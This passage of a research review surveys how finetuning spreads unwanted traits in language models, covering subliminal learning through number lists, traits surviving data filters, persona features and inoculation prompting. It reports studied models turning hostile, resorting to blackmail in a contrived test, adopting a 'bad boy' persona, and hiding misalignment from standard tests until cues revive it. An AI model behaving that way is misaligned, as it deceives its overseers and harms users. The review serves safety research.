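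Even then, the overlap might be a by-product of the association and not the way finetuning's effects spread. To check this, the researchers would need to push the two directions apart in a trained model without changing its performance, then finetune it again. Hahm and colleagues' rubber-duck experiment provides partial evidence, because steering towards one habit brought out the other almost as often after they removed the linear overlap. So association can couple behaviours through something other than overlapping directions.

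### The same interference as a cause of lost abilities

Finetuning on a narrow task often makes a model worse at other tasks. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) also attributes this to interference, but drops the assumption that feature directions stay fixed. In its theory, finetuning creates new overlaps between them.

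In varied pretraining text, features are seldom active together, and keeping their directions nearly perpendicular prevents one from being read as another. In a narrow dataset, the task's features are active together almost all the time. Distinguishing them no longer lowers the loss, and a network that is short of dimensions can lower it by merging them into one.

Suppose two perpendicular features a and b merge into the single direction u = (a + b)/√2. On the finetuning data, where both features have the value 1, the activations are a + b = √2·u, so the network loses nothing. On ordinary text where only a is active, the network keeps only the part of a that lies along u, which is ½(a + b). Both features then have the value 0.5, although a should be 1 and b should be 0. If N features merge and only one is active, each has the value 1/N. These errors push the final activations towards tokens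 associated with the finetuning task. If the push is large enough, one of those tokens gets a higher score than the correct one.

If overlapping features cause forgetting, the distinction between forgetting and entanglement would blur, because the damage would depend on which skill the model had learned. Chen and colleagues found errors that fit this pattern. They finetuned Mistral-7B to answer yes or no to whether two sentences mean the same thing, then tested it on unrelated tasks. In four of the ten most common kinds of new error, "yes" or "no" outscored the right token, for a total of 10,457 cases. After finetuning on code instructions, eight of the ten most common kinds involved a wrong digit. After finetuning on school mathematics, seven did, but the three most common did not.

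Chen and colleagues also designed a training penalty called AEGIS, which uses a broad set of other tasks and limits how far finetuning may shift the gap between the right token's score and each competitor's. In Qwen2.5-7B, AEGIS led to fewer cases than the average of seven other methods in which a wrong token newly outscored the right one, with 25.7% fewer for a task about logical implication, 35.4% fewer for school mathematics and 29.9% fewer for code. Across all 42 combinations of model and task, AEGIS gave higher average accuracy on 44 general benchmarks than ordinary finetuning on the same data, by up to 5.9 percentage points.

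These results are stronger evidence for the penalty than for the theory. AEGIS acts directly on token scores, so it should reduce such errors whatever causes them. Chen and colleagues never measured whether feature directions moved closer together during finetuning, which is the theory's distinctive claim. A model trained to answer "yes" or "no" might just become more likely to produce those words everywhere, without merging any features. The accuracy tables also omit the models' scores before finetuning, so they do not show how much ability the models lost. The error counts are inconsistent too. For school mathematics, 18.6 million wrong tokens outscored right ones in the original model. Adding the 2.3 million new cases after ordinary finetuning and subtracting the 5.7 million corrected ones gives 15.1 million, but the paper reports 4.4 million.

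The theory also does not extend easily to emergent misalignment. Merging affects features that are active together in the finetuning data, and the insecure-code examples contain no hostility. A model that merged its features for Python, file handling and security flaws should produce stray code in other conversations. For it to become hostile instead, a feature for hostility would have to be active during finetuning even though nothing in the text expresses hostility.

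## Traits carried by data that do not mention them

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and have since published it in *Nature*. It is the purest known case of coupling, because the training data and the trait share no meaning. Insecure code and hostility, by contrast, have some meaning in common, since a malicious programmer might produce both.

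### Learning to like cats from numbers

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. It starts with copies of one language model. One copy, the teacher, gets an instruction saying that it loves a certain animal. The researchers show the teacher a few numbers at a time and ask it to continue the list. They discard every reply that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers, which removes any mention of the animal, and keep 10,000 of the rest. A second copy, the student, trains on these lists without the instruction. A control student trains on lists from a copy that never had the instruction. The researchers then ask both students for their favourite animal.

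Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher biased towards cats. The student named the cat in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for the control student.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists. Given one of each, it picked the teacher's list about 53% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

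The effect is inconsistent. In the same study, Ministral 8B acquired almost none of any teacher's preferences. Qwen became less likely than the control to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured those animals. Only about half of Qwen's replies to the animal question were still clean answers, so training on the lists had disrupted more than its choice of animal.

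### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. If a student and a teacher start from the same weights, a small step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any inputs, cannot move the student away from the teacher on the teacher's objective.

The proof is short. Suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss L, which might measure how rarely it names the owl. Its weights change by Δ_T = −ε∇L. The student, still at the shared starting weights, now takes a small step to bring its outputs on some input x closer to the teacher's. Let J be the table of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs on x differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, so with a squared-error loss the student's step is

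Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T.

To first order, this step changes the teacher's loss by

∇L·Δ_S = −(1/ε) Δ_T·Δ_S = −(η/ε) |JΔ_T|².

A squared length is never negative, so the teacher's loss either falls or stays the same. It stays the same only if the teacher's own step left its outputs on x unchanged. Otherwise, the student reproduces the change in outputs by moving weights that the teacher moved, and some of those weights also affect the answer about owls.

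For example, the two-weight model from earlier, with s = 1, outputs u + v on medical prompts and u on all others. One training step on medical prompts moves the teacher's weights (u, v) from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), so its output on medical prompts is 0.2. A student that starts at (0, 0) and imitates the teacher only on other prompts ends at (0.1, 0). Its output on medical prompts rises to 0.1, half the teacher's shift, although it was never trained on them.

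A student that starts at (0.3, −0.3) also outputs 0 on medical prompts at first. But imitating the teacher on other prompts lowers u from 0.3 to 0.1, which changes the student's output on medical prompts to −0.2, further from the teacher's.

The theorem assumes the shared start, a teacher that has taken a single small gradient step on the objective in question, and a student that takes a single small step of plain gradient descent to match the teacher's outputs. The number experiments violate nearly all of these assumptions. Students train for thousands of steps, usually with a variant of Adam, on sampled and filtered numbers instead of the teacher's probabilities. Often the teacher's weights have not changed, because its preference comes from an instruction. So the guarantee doesn't strictly cover these experiments, and the elephant result shows that it can fail in them. The theorem also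 concerns only the direction of the student's change. Madl (2026) points out in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that it settles whether a trait can transfer but not how much of it will.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also designed a test closer to the theorem, using small classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran it from 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the first ten. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

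The student never trained on a digit or a label, yet it classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, with runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. With a different network, Li, Ying and colleagues measured 75.2% accuracy when teacher and student shared their starting weights and 9.5% when they didn't.

Kitkana and Arora also checked whether the theorem's mechanism persists over many training steps. The gradient for matching the extra outputs pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of only 0.0075. When they removed that component from each step, classification accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the extra outputs just as well. So a solution that separated the two behaviours fitted the training data equally well, but ordinary gradient descent didn't find it because nothing in the loss favoured it.

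### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between language models with different starting weights, and many researchers concluded that a shared start was necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models whose starting weights and order of pretraining data they could vary separately. They counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

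| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four rates are well above chance, so a shared start is not necessary for the effect. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a shared start is sufficient. But the effect between unrelated models is usually tiny, and the strongest cases in Pythia often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. In a second family, OLMo, the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when both the starting weights and the pretraining text differed.

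When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, same-model pairs no longer had a consistent advantage. But those probabilities include animal names, so the student can learn from them even if no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues used only the ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded animal names, transfer dropped sharply in same-model pairs and almost vanished from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

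### What links a number to an animal

One explanation is that the model's last layer links some tokens because the vectors it uses to score them (their output vectors) overlap. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Zur and colleagues that this overlap ties some numbers to some animals. If the vectors for "owl" and "087" overlap, a teacher model that favours owls will write "087" a little more often, and a student model that learns to write "087" will become a little more likely to say "owl".

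Later tests suggest that this is not the general explanation. Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens without such ties, and the preferences still transferred. The transfer depended on the few places in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers.

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, looked for links between numbers and animals without any finetuning, by instructing models to love a number and then asking for their favourite animal. The overlap between output vectors predicted the answers weakly in Llama 3.1 8B (an average correlation of 0.19) and even more weakly in the 70B version (0.11). The link seen in Llama did not appear in two small Qwen models, which split numbers into digits. These results make the last layer an unlikely source of the strong transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, although the experiment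 did not test what happens in training.

The last layer carries some traits. Madl trained students to match a teacher that favoured a particular name, but excluded that name from the loss. The students' average probability of producing it still rose to 0.40. Making the name's output vector orthogonal to its nearest neighbours prevented this, while random changes of the same size did not. The neighbours are often related words, though, so this coupling depends partly on meaning. A tendency to agree with users also transferred, but mainly through the earlier layers.

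In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of what happens in those layers. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations. In conversation, the vector makes the model favour the animal. When the model writes numbers, the same vector shifts its choices in ways specific to that model. A student trained to imitate the numbers learns a similar vector and so acquires the preference. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the lists, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Unlike the theorem, this explanation covers teachers whose weights never changed. It also helps explain why preferences for some animals do not transfer. For four animals, the vector could not change the model's stated favourite, and the preference did not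 transfer either.

A student could also match the lists by learning only which digits the teacher tends to write. Nief and colleagues found that the LoRA rank affects which solution training reaches. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while full finetuning transferred neither. Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning in a small model with full finetuning and plain gradient descent, so Nief and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is an artefact of LoRA.

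The learned preference also depends on the surrounding text. Nief and colleagues trained students under Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that names the model. At LoRA rank 32, a student trained on lists from a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% under an empty one. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect.

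Researchers disagree about whether the signal lies in individual numbers or in their arrangement. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network, which would explain why shuffling the numbers usually destroys the signal. But Tang and colleagues replaced every number with an independent random draw that matched only how often the teacher wrote each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

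### Changing a preference with no teacher

In November 2026, Long and Paulo showed in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* that selecting which numbers a model trains on is enough to create a preference. Their lists came from an ordinary random number generator, with every number from 0 to 999 equally likely.

They first trained Llama-3.2-1B on all the lists. For each number in the lists, they then estimated how far a training step on it would push this model towards answering "elephant" instead of other animals, using the inner product of the two gradients. Finally, they trained a fresh copy on the same lists but masked some of the numbers so that they no longer counted towards the loss.

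The untrained model named the elephant in 17% of answers. Masking the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants raised this to 80%, and masking the 27% that pushed hardest towards them lowered it to almost zero. Masking numbers at random made little difference. The effect was spread across many numbers rather than coming from a few. When the researchers ranked the numbers by their estimated push and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% across the ranking. Masking had less effect for some other animals, and the rate for polar bears barely changed.

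Information about elephants entered the training only through the choice of what to mask, and that choice depended on the model's own gradients. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe from different random seeds. Estimates made before any training on numbers worked much less well, raising the elephant rate to only 25–28%. So the relevant couplings may partly form during finetuning, as they seemed to in the Mistral model trained on insecure code.

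### Traits that survive filtering

Developers often finetune a new model on answers written by an older one, after filtering out answers that show unwanted behaviour. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* examined why such filters work badly. The researchers finetuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts and varied only which model had written the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the finetuned model often doubted that the year was 2026 and used blackmail in a contrived test. With answers from other companies' models, both traits largely disappeared. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended little on which model had written the answers.

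The researchers then picked out the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with answers from the other models removed the confusion about dates. Dropping the prompts instead had almost no effect. The researchers found similar results for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role play.

As in the two-weight model, leaving prompts out of the training set doesn't stop training on other prompts from changing how the model answers them. Without the date prompts, no training examples counteract the effect of the other 9,266 answers on how the model responds to date prompts.

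Filtering text may not help at all if the teacher didn't write it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own answers to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher only scored the tokens. The students still became misaligned, more so than students trained on the teacher's answers. For a given teacher, the choice of data changed how much misalignment transferred, but the teacher determined which kinds of task showed the most misalignment.

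Google DeepMind counts its own result as evidence against subliminal learning because the two Gemini models had different starting weights. That argument is weaker now that Tang and colleagues have found transfer between unrelated models. Still, whole answers in English can contain mild versions of a trait that a filter misses, and the doubts about the date seem more likely to have spread this way than through a hidden code. A careful reader might find such hints in English answers, but Long and Paulo's lists contain none. An inspector might notice which numbers the training had skipped, but without the particular model's weights, nobody could tell that skipping them would make it prefer elephants.

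## Traits coupled because pretraining data associate them

Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely than most to be hostile, and a model pretrained on text by millions of people could have learned this association. Finetuning on insecure code would then strengthen the model's representation of the kind of person who writes such code, along with that person's other traits. On this explanation, the model couples the behaviours because they occur together in the pretraining text, whether or not the network is short of dimensions.

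*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the idea. Its first premise is that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, because predicting text requires predicting the people who write it and appear in it. Its second premise is that later training refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the model answers users. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

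### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would answer the request as the example does. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.1% that the Assistant is a malicious programmer, 20% that it is a careless one and 79.9% that it is a competent and honest one. The malicious programmer leaves an unannounced security hole in 90% of answers, the careless one in 30% and the honest one in 2%. By Bayes' rule, each character's probability after some examples is proportional to its starting probability times the probability that it would have written them. The probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 1.2% after one insecure answer, 55% after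 five and 99.7% after ten.

If the careless programmer also leaves holes in 90% of answers, the examples no longer distinguish carelessness from malice, and the probability of malice never rises above about 0.5%, however many examples there are. So the account predicts hostility only if the flaws are more typical of malicious programmers than of careless ones. Gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly, but the same condition should roughly hold.

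The account also covers side effects unrelated to malice. A model finetuned on obsolete bird names answered as if it lived in the nineteenth century, when most people who used those names lived. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no training example had shown it answering in German.

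The rubber-duck experiment is more direct evidence because Hahm and colleagues created the association in documents they wrote. But those documents described a few characters with unusual consistency. Ordinary pretraining text links insecure code to hostility much more loosely, if at all.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle-layer activations from pretraining text. They finetuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Then they measured how much each feature's activity changed on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers.

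This comparison produced 1,000 candidate features. The researchers tested them by steering and kept the ten with the strongest effects. Adding one of these to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting one from the finetuned models made them less misaligned.

The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In conversations, it responds to prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by having the model play a character. Its increase separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including one that responds to long passages of satirical bad advice.

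In the same work, the researchers also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. When they rewarded wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned in many of the subjects they tried. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the misalignment is unlikely to have come from hints hidden in the training text. They suggest that the training drew on something already in the model. After this training, the reasoning that o3-mini writes before it answers sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

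However, the persona account fits the evidence only if finetuning can strengthen a mixture of characters, in proportions that depend on the data, rather than one evil character. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature reduced its accuracy. Models finetuned on different data also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's pattern of misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) similarly reports that, across eight behaviours, models with about the same overall rate of misalignment differed greatly in which behaviours had changed.

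### Which texts the features respond to

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful finetuning. Features chosen at random from among the most changed almost never had such an effect.

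The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features that caused misalignment. They used an open collection that is probably similar to the companies' pretraining data, because the companies have not published theirs. Some features responded to stories about villains and accounts of domination, and others to mockery or cynicism on almost any topic.

Finetuning on these documents gave less clear results. Vetter and colleagues recast human-written documents as answers to invented requests and trained three models on them. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent 32% of the time. They then had a language model write new request-answer pairs inspired by the same documents. After training on these pairs, 10.4% of answers were misaligned and 9.6% were incoherent. Training the same model at the same learning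 rate on pairs inspired by random documents gave 4.0% misaligned answers.

The villainous content matters, but it isn't enough. Vetter and colleagues suggest that finetuning attaches an existing character to the role of Assistant, and that a story about a villain would not do this. Alternatively, text in the style of a web page may disrupt a chat model too much for any clear trait to appear. They could distinguish between these explanations by having people write the requests and answers.

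A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it. Testing whether it helped requires changing the pretraining data, as Tice and colleagues (2026) did in an experiment cited by Marks and colleagues. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the data made the resulting assistants behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made them behave better. This supports the claim that assistants draw on characters in pretraining text, though the experiment concerned AI characters and did not test the link between insecure code and malice.

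### A persona subspace that exists before finetuning

Both feature searches began by comparing a misaligned model with an aligned one. Nadaf instead found the relevant directions before any harmful finetuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described.

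Nadaf did this in four domains, including medicine and code, and summarised the differences in each domain with four directions. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.0008. The model therefore represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly similar ways.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout finetuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model at increasing strength raised the rate from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers. The removal result is more informative because it shows that finetuning on harmful data relied on directions the model already had, whereas adding a direction for reckless speakers would be expected to make a model reckless.

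In another version, Nadaf removed the same directions from the weight updates and left the activations alone. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the intervention, and learned the narrow task nearly as well.

The likely reason is that a model can activate an existing persona without learning it again. A change in one layer alters the inputs to later layers, whose existing weights can then produce activity along the persona directions. In three models that other researchers had already made misaligned, only 0.3% of the total weight change lay along these directions. But the two interventions are not perfectly comparable, because the activation experiment involved training seven types of weight matrix and the weight experiment involved training two.

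In Nadaf's interpretation, the subspace represents the author, and finetuning on bad advice changes that representation. The evidence comes from one model that had already been trained as an assistant, so it doesn't show that pretraining created the subspace. It also doesn't rule out superposition, because removing the persona directions would prevent the side effect just as well if the feature for insecure code overlapped with them by accident.

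### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues consider the persona account misleading because they found that misalignment after finetuning weakens as prompts become less similar to the training data in the original model's activations (see the section on shortcuts). They argue that a model that had simply adopted a villainous persona would be misaligned whatever the prompt.

To check this, they compared models finetuned on insecure code with models that had only received an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between a prompt's distance from the finetuning data and the malice of the answer:

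| Model | Finetuned | Instructed to be evil | Shown evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The finetuned models behave consistently, but the effect of prompting varies by model. Instructing Olmo to be evil produced almost exactly the same correlation as finetuning, while the same instruction produced a strong correlation in the opposite direction in Gemma. Evil personas therefore have no standard pattern that the finetuned models fail to match. The results are still evidence against a complete and uniform change of character.

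Distance predicts which prompts will get a bad answer, but it doesn't explain why the answer is malicious. A model finetuned on insecure code could instead have given careless answers to nearby prompts, or tried to answer them in Python. The persona and distance accounts could both be right, since the first addresses which trait spreads and the second addresses how far.

Distance explains the effects of small changes to a prompt less well. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the malice scores of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100. Distance barely predicted these changes, with correlations of −0.06 to −0.12. A direction fitted to the original model's activations on other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. The original model's activations therefore help predict where the trait will appear, but similarity to the average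 training prompt captures only part of that information.

### Inoculation prompting

If finetuning works by changing what a model infers about a character, researchers should be able to change the side effect without changing the training answers. Wichers and colleagues and Daniel Tan and colleagues separately developed inoculation prompting for this purpose in 2025. The prompts request the unwanted behaviour during training only.

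If the user asked for a security hole, all three programmers in the example might supply one 90% of the time, so the probability of malice would stay at 0.1%. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which encourages acting rather than bullying. This explanation fits the finding that GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned when trained on the teaching version of the insecure-code data.

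This looks like strong evidence for the persona account, but there is a simpler explanation. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the effect of an added instruction s on an answer y to a request x as

A = log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x),

where p is the original model's probability. Suppose an insecure answer has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 50% with it. A is then 3.9, and the loss on the answer starts at 0.7 instead of 4.6. Finetuning has less to change, so every side effect might shrink, whatever its cause. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out the behaviour more strongly also inoculated better, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). Both explanations predict this.

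Nadaf's measurement of the first training step helps separate them. Adding an inoculation instruction made the step point less towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions, even after correcting for the size of the gradient. A scrambled instruction of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. The instruction therefore changed both what the model began to learn and how much. Nadaf did not check whether the difference lasted to the end of training.

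Inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on insecure code, on answers in the persona of Hitler and on obvious lies. In each case, the models appeared aligned on ordinary questions, but the misalignment returned with the inoculation prompt and with harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning.

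*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a specially trained token instead of an ordinary description of the unwanted behaviour. Mentioning quarantine in the prompt raised misalignment from 0.17 to 0.37 on questions unlike the training data, and negating the instruction often failed to prevent this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that best revived an inoculated behaviour produced internal states close to those from the training prompts. Similarity of internal state predicted the revival better than similarity of wording.

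These results suggest that inoculation not only makes the answers innocent but also teaches the model to associate the behaviour with the prompt, as the classifier in *Homeopathic Learning* learned to associate a label with a white patch. If inoculation only made the answers innocent, there would be no malicious character for a prompt with the opposite meaning to revive. Riché and Warncke (2026), as summarised in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), make the related argument that part of the benefit comes from having a fixed prompt during training, whatever it says.

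The persona account is still needed even if the model has learned a condition for the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that the returning behaviour was worse than anything in the training data. A cue that retrieved only the trained behaviour would not have this effect, so the cue seems to retrieve a broader character.

### Blocking the persona during finetuning

Other interventions leave the training data unchanged and alter what the model can represent. In concept ablation finetuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers finetune a model normally and look for unwanted concepts in its activations. They then finetune the original model again, removing those concepts' directions throughout the run. This cut misaligned answers about tenfold while the models still learned the intended task. Nadaf's similar intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour, but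 in that case the narrow behaviour was itself harmful advice.

*BLOCK-EM* penalises the unwanted features instead of removing them. Let zₖ be the activity of feature k in the model being trained and zₖ⁰ its activity in the original model. For features that increase with misalignment, the training loss becomes

L + λ Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²,

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. The penalty applies only when a feature rises above its original level, and λ controls its strength. For features that decrease with misalignment, the penalty works the other way round.

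The penalty applied to 20 features, chosen by comparing Llama-3.1-8B before and after finetuning on wrong financial advice. Without the penalty, 40% of the finetuned model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent.

Blocking the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other harmful datasets, including one of vulnerable code. Across six domains, a penalty of intermediate strength reduced misalignment by 93% on average and weakened the trained behaviour by only 4%. Blocking random features did not work. The transfer between domains suggests that several datasets share a trait, as the persona account predicts. The results also show that the network could learn to give bad advice with little broad misalignment when a penalty discouraged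 the broader change.

After more passes through the training data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this. The researchers found other features in the same layer that could now produce misalignment, and blocking those as well kept the rate of misalignment lower. The original 20 features were evidently only one way to represent the trait. The return also suggests that the trait still slightly lowered the training loss after the model had learned the narrow behaviour, although the experiment did not measure this directly.

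Preventative steering seems to do the opposite of blocking an unwanted trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes these directions as patterns of activity that control a model's character. During finetuning only, the researchers added the unwanted trait's direction to the activations. The resulting models showed less of the trait than models finetuned without steering. If the added direction already supplies the malice that makes the training answers more likely, gradient descent pushes the weights less strongly toward malice.

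Subtracting the direction during training should then strengthen the trait, because the weights have to compensate for what was subtracted. Drake and Eberstadt observed this in a model with 7 billion parameters, where misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%, though with only one run per condition. Chen and colleagues also tried penalising the trait's direction, and Nadaf recounts that the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Together with the return of misalignment in *BLOCK-EM*, these results suggest that the training answers favour the trait. If the trait came only from an accidental overlap between two features, nothing would drive gradient descent to restore it in another way.

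### Mixing in harmless data

A mixture of good and bad answers gives weaker evidence of a malicious character than bad answers alone, so adding harmless examples should reduce misalignment. OpenAI's researchers varied the proportion of bad answers in a training set of 6,000 examples. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned once 75% of the code was insecure, or once 25% of the health advice was wrong. But the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad, before the standard tests detected any misalignment.

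Dubiński and colleagues found a likely reason for this gap. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to put its answers in a Python template, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the training examples were insecure.

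The association can involve topic as well as format. In another experiment, the training set consisted of recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The finetuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when asked for help with boredom on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes did more to limit the malicious behaviour to fish-related prompts than to prevent it.

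Finetuning a misaligned model on harmless data can also leave misalignment that standard tests miss. OpenAI's researchers made a misaligned GPT-4o pass their tests again by finetuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned a misaligned model on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. It then passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts contained code-related cues. OpenAI's repaired model might also have misbehaved if tested with such cues.

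Studies have also produced conflicting results on whether harmless data helps even on ordinary questions. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigated the conflict in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and found that no single property of the harmless data explained it. Much of the conflict came from the standard test questions, which are short. Making them longer substantially changed the measured rates of misalignment. Harmless datasets that worked could be predicted from a region of the model's activations, and rewriting other harmless data to fall within this region made it much more effective.

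These results are better explained by a trait that depends on context. The proportion of bad examples matters, as the persona account predicts, but so does whether the harmless examples resemble the situations in which the model must later behave well.

### What the account would have to rule out

One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *the persona selection model* could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and well-meaning, so if finetuning on it had left models harmless, supporters could have said that the models had correctly inferred an ordinary bad programmer. The commenter wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

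One of the essay's authors replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, and that nobody should have counted a harmless model as evidence for the account. A later commenter estimated that about a sixth of the examples give every user of a machine full access to a file, although nobody asked for it. The commenter was unconvinced, because programmers often do this to get rid of an error message, but agreed that the result with bird names was harder to explain away.

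In the calculation with three programmers, the result after thousands of examples depends mainly on how much more likely a malicious programmer is than a careless one to write these particular answers, and little on how rare malicious programmers are. Researchers can measure this difference before finetuning by presenting each training answer to the pretrained model as the work of a malicious, careless or honest programmer and comparing the probabilities it assigns. If malice made the answers no more probable than carelessness did, hostility could not arise as a side effect under this account, so finding it would be evidence against the account.

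The account also predicts that bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount on one. Nadaf tested this by dividing a fixed amount of harmful data among four domains, and the results depended on the measure. Training on the mixture raised the probability of misaligned answers more than adding together four separately trained updates did, but it raised the preference for misaligned over aligned answers less. Of the answers the four-domain model actually gave, 26.9% were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one domain, but chance could explain the difference.

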